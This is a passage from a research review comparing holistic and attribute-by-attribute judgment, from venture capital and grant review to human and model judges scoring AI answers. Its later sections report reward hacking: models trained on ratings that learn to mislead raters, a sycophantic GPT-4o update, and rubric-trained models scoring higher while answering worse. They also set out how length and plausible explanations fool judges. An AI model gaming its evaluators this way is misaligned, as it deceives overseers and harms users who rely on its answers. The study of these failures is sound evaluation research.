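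A board could keep its discussion and still use the evidence on rules by showing members the equally weighted average next to the profile and asking them to record a reason if they vote against it. It could also add the members' private overall ratings as one more score, as the army did. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony are probably right that many executives would object, but a board that has agreed to withhold all general remarks has already accepted a more irritating constraint.

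When a rule puts make-or-break assessments first, a noisy rating just below the cutoff will sometimes eliminate a good option whose other scores could have made up for it. This risk is small when the assessment has a checkable answer, such as whether a prototype works, but larger when it is someone's opinion of the founders.

### A venture capital firm

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also describe an investment firm they call VC Co. that rebuilt its process along these lines. The partners first discussed which factors should decide an investment. One factor was the quality of the founders, which they split into problem-solving, technical skill, resilience and open-mindedness. The factors reflected the firm's own investment philosophy.

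The firm replaced letter grades with what it calls a slate, a list of the dozens of founders it has dealt with. To rate a new founder's technical skill, the partners ask whether she belongs with "Anna" and the five others they consider the most skilled, or with "Bob" in the second quartile. If the list has 40 names and they place her just below the tenth, she is at about the 75th percentile. This reduces the noise that arises when one partner gives an A to every promising founder and another almost never does. Each new founder then joins the slate, which improves the scale over time.

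But the halo effect may also distort the slate. If Anna's company later sold for a fortune, the partners will probably remember her as resilient, open-minded and technically brilliant. They will then compare newcomers with her reputation on every dimension, and someone with a similar manner could do well on all of them.

The firm also banned summaries of the case for investing until the partners had reviewed every rating. Its staff said the new process saved time, and they pointed to several investments where they thought it had led to a distinctly better decision. The firm had no quantitative results yet.

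Dawes's paper, published forty years earlier, gives two reasons to discount the staff's examples. People remember their successful judgments more easily than their failures. They can also make their own predictions come true. For example, a waiter who expects a poor tip may neglect the table and get a poor tip as a result. A venture capital firm gives its favourite companies money, advice and introductions, so a good outcome partly reflects the firm's help. And nobody knows what the partners would have decided about the same companies under the old process.

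No controlled test of the protocol seems to have appeared in the seven years since the article. A single firm would struggle to run one. Suppose the protocol raised the validity of the firm's decisions from 0.28 to 0.44, as large a gain as Kuncel and colleagues found for rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the firm would need about 460 decisions with known outcomes under each procedure. A venture capital firm that makes 10 investments a year would need about 90 years to make those 920 decisions.

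Testing for noise is much easier. A firm could give the same 30 proposals to four partners, two using the protocol and two using the old process, and see which pair agreed more closely. It could also test whether the protocol helps partners resist a persuasive impression. Some partners could watch an impressive product demonstration before rating the founders, while others read a plain description of the same product. If the protocol works as intended, the demonstration should raise the founders' ratings less among partners who use it. The firm could finish both tests within a month, without waiting for any company to succeed or fail.

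### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They said the old bullets often failed to stop a person from firing back and the new ones would ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and the public hearings became a debate over particular bullets.

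Dawes retells what happened next from a 1976 paper by Adelman and Kenneth Hammond, the psychologist who later tested the highway engineers. They thought the hearings had confused the policy question of what a police bullet should achieve with the physical question of what a particular bullet does to a body. Because people debated each bullet as a whole, politicians and ballistics experts were each making judgments outside their expertise.

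Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which properties mattered, and arrived at three:

- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three dimensions without having to say which bullet the police should buy. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

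According to the ratings, a more effective bullet was not necessarily more harmful, contrary to an assumption behind the dispute. Injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how deeply a bullet penetrated, while stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound. The winning bullet had greater stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the police had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

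Equal weights get too much credit for this result. The winning bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so it would have scored higher under any sensible weights. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet was no better than one of these on either stopping effectiveness or harm, and worse on at least one of them. Any weighting would have picked one of the eight, but which one depended on the weights, because among those eight a gain in stopping effectiveness always came with more harm.

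The experts' ratings of injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting all three dimensions equally counted harm roughly twice and stopping effectiveness once. The Uncertainty Project's *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a summary for managers, recommends "orthogonal" assessments for this reason. Splitting one consideration into two doubles its weight without anyone having argued for it. A police chief who noticed this could fairly have asked for stopping effectiveness to count double, which might have led to a different choice among the eight bullets.

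The case shows that people can settle a bitter dispute this way, since the parties agreed on what a bullet should do even though they could not agree on which one to use. It is harder to judge how much advocacy affected the scores, because experts who had taken sides could still have biased their ratings. But an advocate has less room to distort a claim about how deep a bullet goes, which can be tested by firing at a target, than a verdict on whether the bullet is humane.

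### Grant review at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health once refused to have its reviewers rate grant proposals attribute by attribute. It later adopted separate scores and has recently dropped some of them. From 2009, reviewers scored most research proposals from 1 (best) to 9 on significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. They also gave an overall impact score, based on judgment rather than an average of the other five. A famous scientist at a prestigious university could score well on investigators and environment before the reviewer had considered the project.

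For most research proposals due on or after 25 January 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) groups its five review criteria into three factors. Reviewers score the importance of the research (significance and innovation) and its rigour and feasibility (approach). They no longer score the third factor, the investigators and their environment. They state only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the proposed work, and must explain why if they are not. The NIH wants to reduce the effect of reputation on reviews.

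This is an unusual use of decomposed judgment because it improves a form by removing a score. A Nobel laureate can score higher than a competent newcomer on a numerical scale, but both should get a yes when the question is simply whether the applicant can do the work.

The weakness is that reviewers still see who is applying. A reviewer who admires the applicant may find the idea more important and the plan more feasible, and can then raise the overall impact score, which is still a holistic judgment. Removing the two scores eliminates the most direct way for reputation to affect the ratings but does not address the halo effect. Eblen and colleagues found in 2016 that the approach score was the strongest predictor of the overall score under the old form, so the two deleted scores may have had fairly little influence to begin with.

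In a 2021 experiment, Nakamura and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,200 proposals already submitted to the agency, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists, both in the standard form and with identifying details removed. In the standard form, white applicants scored about 0.2 standard deviations better than Black applicants on matched proposals. Removing the details cut the gap to about 0.1, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores did not change.

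One explanation is that names and institutions had given the white applicants a halo. Another is that they had written more polished proposals, and that cutting details made these less polished. Reviewers could also still guess some applicants' identities. The experiment therefore does not prove that reputation accounted for half the gap, but it is more direct evidence than any available for the new form, which leaves every name in place.

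The agency does not appear to have published results on whether the new form has changed who gets good scores. A comparison of 2024 with 2025 would be hard to interpret, because the agency's budget and staff went through upheaval in the same period. But unlike a venture capital firm, it has enough cases for a proper experiment, since it reviews tens of thousands of proposals a year. It could send the same proposals to two panels, one using each form, and check whether well-known applicants lose their advantage on the new one.

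## Experiments on people and models rating AI outputs

Most answers that AI models give to legal or medical questions can't be checked against an answer key, so people or other AI models, which researchers call model judges, have to rate them. Developers use these ratings to compare models, pick the best of several answers to one question, and train the next model. Like a hiring committee, both kinds of rater can give one overall verdict or separate scores for different criteria.

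### How people and models give ratings

The standard method in training, as Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes it, is the pairwise preference. A person reads a question and two answers side by side and selects the better one. The Bradley–Terry model then turns many such choices into a strength θ for each answer. It assumes that

probability that A beats B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

If A's strength is 0.7 higher than B's, raters should choose A about 67% of the time. Single choices are noisy. The 50 people in Wu's study agreed with the labels in a public data set only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

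A rater can also give a single answer an overall score, say from 1 to 5, or work through a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, from atomic rubrics, which reduce quality to yes-or-no questions. For a question about a rash, an analytic rubric might have separate scores out of five for accuracy and clarity, while an atomic rubric might include the question "Does the answer tell the patient to see a doctor if a fever develops?" Both kinds of rubric decompose the judgment. Overall scores and pairwise preferences are holistic, although a rater giving a preference also has a second answer to compare.

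Developers have also begun to train models on rubric scores, partly because they hope that length and polish will raise an answer's score less on a checklist than in a holistic rating. To test this, researchers have to keep the material fixed and change only the rating method, as Arkes and colleagues did with convention talks.

### Fifty-one lawyers and three levels of quality

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. Legal work has no obvious outcome to check ratings against, because whether a client wins also depends on the facts and the judge, so the researchers created the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks included drafting questions for a first client interview and finding the clauses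 in a contract that a change of ownership would trigger.

The model Claude Opus 4.6 then did each task at three levels, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level so that no result would depend on one unusual text. They also kept the levels fairly close in quality. When the model GPT-5.4 compared texts in pairs, it preferred the excellent one to the good one 69% of the time, and the good one to the intermediate one 67% of the time.

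Each lawyer rated each task by only one method, alternating between methods from task to task. With the rubric method, the lawyer scored three texts, one from each level, against a list that legal experts had written for that task. The lists had between 2 and 26 items, with points for substance, style and structure, and deductions for faults such as invented facts. With the preference method, the lawyer compared three such texts in pairs and picked the better one each time. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

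Preferences matched the intended order far better than rubric scores did. The researchers pooled everyone's judgments on a task, ranked the three levels, and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two adjacent levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Averaged over the 30 tasks, it was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. The median time was 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

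The gap is much smaller for a single judgment. One preference favoured the better text 66.9% of the time, while a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling judgments widens the gap. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each were right 67% of the time and they erred independently, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling improved the rubric scores little, which suggests that much of their error was shared. Everyone who scored a task used the same list, so all their scores missed whatever it left out.

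The table shows the share of the 30 tasks in which the better level came out ahead in the pooled ratings, for the lawyers and for GPT-5.4 as a judge.

| Rater and method | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, preferences | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Lawyers, rubrics | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Lawyers, rubrics without deductions | 63% | 53% | 63% |
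| GPT-5.4, preferences | 87% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, rubrics | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, rubrics without deductions | 73% | 57% | 83% |

The last two rows show how a rule for combining scores can go wrong. GPT-5.4 gave the better texts more points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average, from intermediate to excellent), but it also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The excellent texts were longer, so they presumably offered more to find fault with. The totals were about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent texts scored lowest. In Dawes's terms, the deductions were a cue with the wrong sign. Without them, the model's rubric scores ordered the levels correctly in 71% of cases on average, the same as its preferences. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, and removing the deductions hardly helped the lawyers.

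### Ties and missing attributes

For the lawyers, the main problem was that the items often didn't distinguish between the texts. Two texts from different quality levels got the same points on a given item about three quarters of the time. For example, if an item gives a point for mentioning a notice period, two memos that mention it both get the point, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses the deadline. When the points did differ, the better text got more points only slightly more often than the worse one. The excellent text got more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

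Yang and colleagues also compared the 84 items in five of the rubrics with the six dimensions they had varied. Of these, 67 matched a dimension, and most of those matched completeness. A memo that took a firm position or handled an ambiguity well probably earned few points for it. Dawes and Corrigan had concluded that the hard part of building a formula is choosing the variables, and these rubrics seem to confirm that.

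Decomposition may not explain the whole gap. The lawyers who gave preferences judged holistically, but they also saw two texts together, and people may find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to place one text on a scale. No group gave each text a single overall score, and none compared two texts attribute by attribute. Adding either group would have helped show which difference mattered.

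### The longer text usually won

The excellent texts were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. A rater who always picked the longer text would have agreed with the intended order in 99.3% of the pairs, so raters could do well on the test by preferring length as well as by judging quality. All eight models tested as judges did better with preferences than with rubrics, but the same problem affects their results. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, picked the intended text 89% of the time with preferences and 46.5% with rubrics, but it could have reached 89% by favoring longer texts, with little legal insight.

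To find out how much length mattered to people, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent text but regenerated the weaker one to be longer than the excellent text by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent text had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version of the weaker one had about 3,000. The lawyers now preferred the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

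A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts. Suppose length adds L points to the 50% that chance would give, and everything else about the excellent text adds Q. Reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the advantage is associated with length. Under the model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent text only 57% of the time if both texts had been the same length. These figures are rough, and the share not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

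If the extra words were padding, the lawyers were misled by a persuasive impression, and preferences did well mainly because the longer text happened to be better. But length may be part of quality in legal work, where a good memo covers unusual cases and explains its reasoning. The regenerated texts may have contained more useful analysis than the short ones they replaced, in which case the lawyers were partly right to change their minds.

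Two details make me suspect that padding explains at least part of the result. In the original pairs, a bigger difference in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer text, as it should have if every extra page added substance. They seem to have noticed which text was longer but not by how much. The most experienced lawyers were also the least impressed by the excellent texts. Those with 20 or more years in practice preferred the higher level 56% of the time, against 74% for those with four to seven years. They may have discounted the extra length, but they may also have had a different idea of quality from the one in the instructions.

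The researchers reversed the lengths only for preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether length affects rubric scores less than preferences. Rubric scores might have shifted just as much, because a longer text has more chances to satisfy each item, or they might have held steady, because the rubrics give no points for length itself. To test this, lawyers could score the same 300 reversed pairs with the rubrics, and the change in scores could be compared with the 26.7-point drop in preferences.

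### Who writes the rubric

If a rubric's weakness lies in its items, much should depend on who writes them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections in which people had already marked the better answer. They kept only difficult pairs. In many, the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, was more neatly formatted or sounded more confident.

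Annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each instruction, without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the annotators' rubric. The table shows how often the judges chose the answer that people had marked as better.

| Model judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
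| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

When judges split the judgment into items they chose themselves, DeepSeek improved a good deal, but the three strongest judges gained only two or three points. The human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. However, besides splitting the judgment, a human rubric gives the judge a person's view of what a good answer must contain. One task was to write code that would translate every possible database query from one language to another, which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, whereas the model's own rubric checked for particular software tools. Using its own rubric, the judge rejected the answer that acknowledged the limit as incomplete and accepted one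 that claimed to handle every case.

Longer lists did not help the models. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of having a model write rubrics. The resulting lists matched between 26% and 54% of the human items, and more than half of the items on each list matched no human item. Sampling up to 32 model-written rubrics per question left accuracy roughly unchanged. By contrast, two randomly chosen human items raised the accuracy of one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, to 75%, and eight raised it to 85%.

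The judges also overruled good checklists. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the checklist required, then chose it anyway because its explanation was better. The same habit made the experts in Meehl's work less accurate than formulas.

Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs to expose the failures of holistic judges, so those judges were bound to do poorly. A rubric's advantage could be much smaller on ordinary pairs.

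### Separate calls for separate scores

Stopping one score from influencing the next is hard with people but easy with a model, because a developer can send each attribute in a separate request, known as a call, and the model has no access to its scores from other calls.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, expected split rubrics to bring model judges closer to human raters. They used pupils' essays and five language models' answers to 50 instructions. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. They measured the judges' agreement with people as a correlation between rankings.

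On the AI answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.54 when both gave one overall score. When both instead answered a list of yes-or-no questions, agreement was 0.46 if GPT-4o got each question in its own call and 0.17 if it got the whole list at once. Llama's figures for the same three conditions were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.17. When a judge answered all the questions together, it leaned towards answering yes to everything. On the essays, the results varied with the writing task, and split rubrics had no consistent advantage.

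These figures do not show that overall scores are more accurate. The researchers compared the model's ratings in each format with people's ratings in the same format, so the standard of comparison differed between formats. People's overall scores agreed with their yes-or-no answers at only 0.53.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) directly measured halo, the correlation that remains among a judge's scores for different attributes after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. The pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analysis fixed before the data came in, covered 12 model judges and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On Brazilian exam essays, which the judges scored on five skills, scoring each skill in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. Halo fell for five of the six cheaper models tested.

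Sunkavalli added this test after registration, so it is exploratory. It is also unclear whether model judges show more halo than trained people. The registered comparison suggested that they do, but it used models' scores on one kind of essay and people's scores on another. When both scored the same essays, the models mostly showed less halo.

Giving each score in a separate call can only stop one score from influencing another. The judge still sees the whole essay in each call, so an elegant style can raise all five scores. Separate calls also don't correct for how strict a judge is overall. On a 1,000-point scale, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, although all 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human scores. Subtracting a judge's average difference from human scores, measured on 100 essays, cut its typical error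 from about 191 points to 160.

The best available check did not find that less halo leads to better scores, though in principle it should. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent model judges rate about 5,000 items from nine sets of material with human labels, including chatbot replies, dialogues and learners' essays. Each judge rated every item twice, once with a separate call for each attribute and once with the whole rubric in one call. The whole-rubric ratings were more accurate by 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3 percentage points. The first two leads came from a single set of essays. Without that set, the whole-rubric ratings differed by −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, all small enough to be chance.

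The two runs were eight days apart, and the companies may have updated their models in between. The human labels could also favour the whole-rubric run. If the human raters scored all the attributes in one sitting, their scores contain some halo, and a judge with a similar halo would match them better.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A wrong answer with a convincing argument attached is a harder test for judges than a long text or a smooth essay. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tests this on 14 model judges. They rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text offered no support. Explanations written to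 persuade worked no better than plain ones. Some judges resisted the explanations well, and two of the six proprietary models became stricter.

One possible defence is to show the judge only part of the argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with people. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The experiments involved no machine learning, as Owain Evans explained when he posted the results. They were meant to test proposals for supervising AI by breaking a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check.

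Judging step by step separated some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants could spot implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Participants judged more accurately with either one or two levels of supporting steps than with none, where they were at chance. That baseline was weak and seems to have been the bare claim without its argument, so the result doesn't show whether people who each see one step do better than one person who reads the whole argument and may be misled by it.

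Checking steps separately can also lead a group to reject true arguments, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a different participant checks each step of a seven-step argument, objecting to a bad step 60% of the time and to a sound step 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to reject the argument, the group rejects 79% of false arguments with one bad step, but also 52% of true arguments whose steps are all sound. Requiring two objections would reject fewer true arguments but miss more false ones. Neither rule would reliably catch a false argument whose steps all look plausible on their own.

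The difficult pairs in *RubricBench* are the closest recent counterpart, because many of their wrong answers look impressive. Without a rubric, the judges' accuracy was sometimes well below 50%, which suggests that appearances misled them. The human rubrics corrected much of this. The benchmark is not a clean test of persuasion, since the totals also include pairs that were hard for other reasons, such as complicated instructions.

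One of its examples shows how a rubric item can count against a confident answer. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, while the other assumes 3% and produces a figure. The model's own rubric covered the arithmetic, so the judge chose the answer with the figure. The human rubric included an item on whether the answer identified the missing rate.

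## Where the comparison with rating AI outputs fails

Most of the evidence for separate scoring comes from judging people, such as students, patients, soldiers and job applicants. Developers who rate AI answers can use the same scoring forms and arithmetic, but their situation differs in where the scores come from, whether anyone can check them and, most importantly, what happens after the rating. When a company trains a model on its ratings, the model's later answers depend on how raters scored its earlier ones.

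### One text behind every score

Dawes predicted the success of graduate students using three cues from separate sources: a test score from a testing company, grades from many teachers, and a measure of selectivity from a college's admissions policy. A teacher who favored a student could raise a grade but not the test score. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity bases all three scores on the same few paragraphs. If confident prose makes the answer look better, it can raise every score, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

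The survey by Chen and colleagues defines a rubric as a set of criteria divided into "mutually independent units". Careful writing can make the items independent, but it does not guarantee independent scores when one judge reads the same text for every item. Developers often do not try to separate the scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of training on rubrics, a single call to a model judge returns the verdicts on all items. Even with separate calls, which reduced halo in Sunkavalli's audit, the judge still reads the whole text each time.

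In hiring, the interview is the closest counterpart to rating an AI output, since one conversation supplies all the scores. One biopsy likewise supplied every feature in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease. But developers have usually trained a chatbot on earlier ratings before anyone rates its latest answer, so that answer, unlike the tissue, may have been shaped to impress raters.

### Ratings without an outcome

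Employers can compare interview scores with later performance, though they measure performance imperfectly. Some AI outputs can be checked much better than that. Developers can run tests on a program, and a computer can verify a formal proof. Developers mostly need ratings for outputs that can't be checked in these ways.

The ideal test of a research plan, for example, would be to carry it out, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, point out that this is slow and expensive, and in medicine also raises ethical problems. They instead trained a model on rubric scores and asked experts to compare its plans with the original model's.

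Many studies measure only the rubric score, with no separate outcome to check it against. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raised a model's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643, a large gain, but on the same kind of score that the training rewarded. Without an outcome, researchers cannot fit the rubric's weights or discover that an item has the wrong sign, and they cannot easily tell which of two rating methods is right when they disagree.

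### Attributes that the rater cannot check

An interviewer cannot observe how reliable a candidate was in an earlier job, but can phone the former employer. A rater who does not know the right dose of a drug, and has no time to look it up, can only judge whether the dose in the answer seems plausible. Even if the form scores accuracy separately, that score partly measures how convincing the answer is.

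Model judges do fairly well on single items. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, a 2025 paper on training with rubrics, compared model judges with experts on 940 items and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for the judge it chose (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, they agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by importance. Most of the disagreements concerned softer attributes such as completeness, specificity and clarity, where a good overall impression can most easily influence a rating.

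Cheaper judges make more mistakes, and many of those mistakes give answers undeserved credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of the items for medical answers and 19.8% for science answers. The figures for GPT-5 were 4.4% and 4.1%.

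An error rate of 10% would do limited harm in a hiring round, because each applicant meets the interviewer once and can only guess at the interviewer's weaknesses. The same error rate matters much more if one judge scores a model's answers thousands of times and the model changes after each round.

### A pool that changes to suit the score

An invented example shows the difference between choosing from a fixed pool and training. Suppose that

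score = quality + 0.5 × impression

where quality and impression vary independently from answer to answer, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company collects 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their standard deviation is 1.12. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.80. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance, so the winner's expected quality is 80% of 2.80, or 2.24. Its expected impression is 1.12, half of which counts towards the score. If the company could see quality directly, the winner's expected quality would be 2.51. The persuasive impression therefore reduces the possible gain by only about a tenth.

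Choosing from a larger pool still pays. The best of 10,000 answers has an expected score of 4.31 and an expected quality of 3.44.

Suppose the producer of the answers can easily raise the impression every answer makes by 4 points but cannot easily raise quality.

| Situation | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Best of 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 1.72 |
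| Best of 100, impression raised by 4 | 4.80 | 2.24 | 5.12 |
| The same, but each point of impression costs 0.25 points of quality | 3.80 | 1.24 | 5.12 |

In the third row, the score rises by 2 points and quality doesn't change. The producer can keep raising the score this way as long as making answers more impressive takes little effort. In the last row, the score is 1 point higher than at the start and quality is 1 point lower. This could happen if extra material makes an answer look thorough but buries the main advice. A company that sees only the scores would think both changes improved the answers.

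A better scoring form helps less here than it does in hiring. Suppose separate scoring cuts the weight of impression from 0.5 to 0.125. In the fixed pool, this raises the winner's expected quality from 2.24 to 2.49, which is almost perfect. During training, the producer then needs 8 points of impression instead of 2 to gain a point of score. That protects the company only if 8 points of impression are harder to produce than one point of quality.

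Job applicants practise and try to work out what the interviewer is scoring, but AI training adapts to its judge on a much larger scale. In one of the experiments described below, a judge scored 8 answers to each of 64 questions in each of 300 rounds of training, or 153,600 answers in all. Each round made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when this process raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

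### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether training can have this effect on human raters. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on ratings. Typically, people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score highly with the reward model.

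Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. The researchers replaced the reward model for programming with two simple tests of the program, because students in a pilot study had relied on such tests. The raters did not know which outputs came from the trained model.

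| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were barely more correct than before. Raters spent slightly more time on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained, so reduced effort does not explain the higher approval. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more correct, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong.

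The experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained saw only a shortened story, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

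Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but the reward hacking did not return, so the change of model may also have mattered. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings.

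Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that people with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer and that many developers shorten their training texts.

The critique is right that the figures in the table do not measure what ordinary RLHF does. Together, the two experiments still support a narrower conclusion useful for designing rating forms. If the source of the reward cannot check the answer, training can improve little except the answer's plausibility, but if it can, accuracy may raise the reward more than persuasion does.

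*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes a similar case in a real product. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, and the model responded approvingly to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. According to the book, preference data can reinforce such behaviour if raters overvalue support and confidence relative to accuracy. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice.

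### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The RLHF experiments relied on overall judgments, and Wen and colleagues left open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. Several 2026 studies that trained models on rubrics bear on that question, although most used AI models as judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge marked which rubric items each answer satisfied, and the weighted total became the reward. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 separately checked answers against the same items, but their grades were not used in training.

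With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The problem was much smaller with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits, with no upward trend.

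The stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts when the panel used the rubrics. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

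Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubric items may explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. They note that this evidence is only correlational, and they ran each training setup once.

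There are no patient outcomes to show which of the two verdicts is right. The raters in *JudgmentBench* seemed to favour longer texts, but here the judges without a rubric chose the shorter answers, which a preference for length cannot explain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to an independent check. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and then scored it on two lists of criteria. The first was the detailed kind of rubric that developers usually report. The second, which the researchers kept out of training, came from a consensus of physicians and tested whether the answer got the main decision right, for example by clearly telling someone to seek emergency care. Training raised the first score from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered the second from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters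 and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

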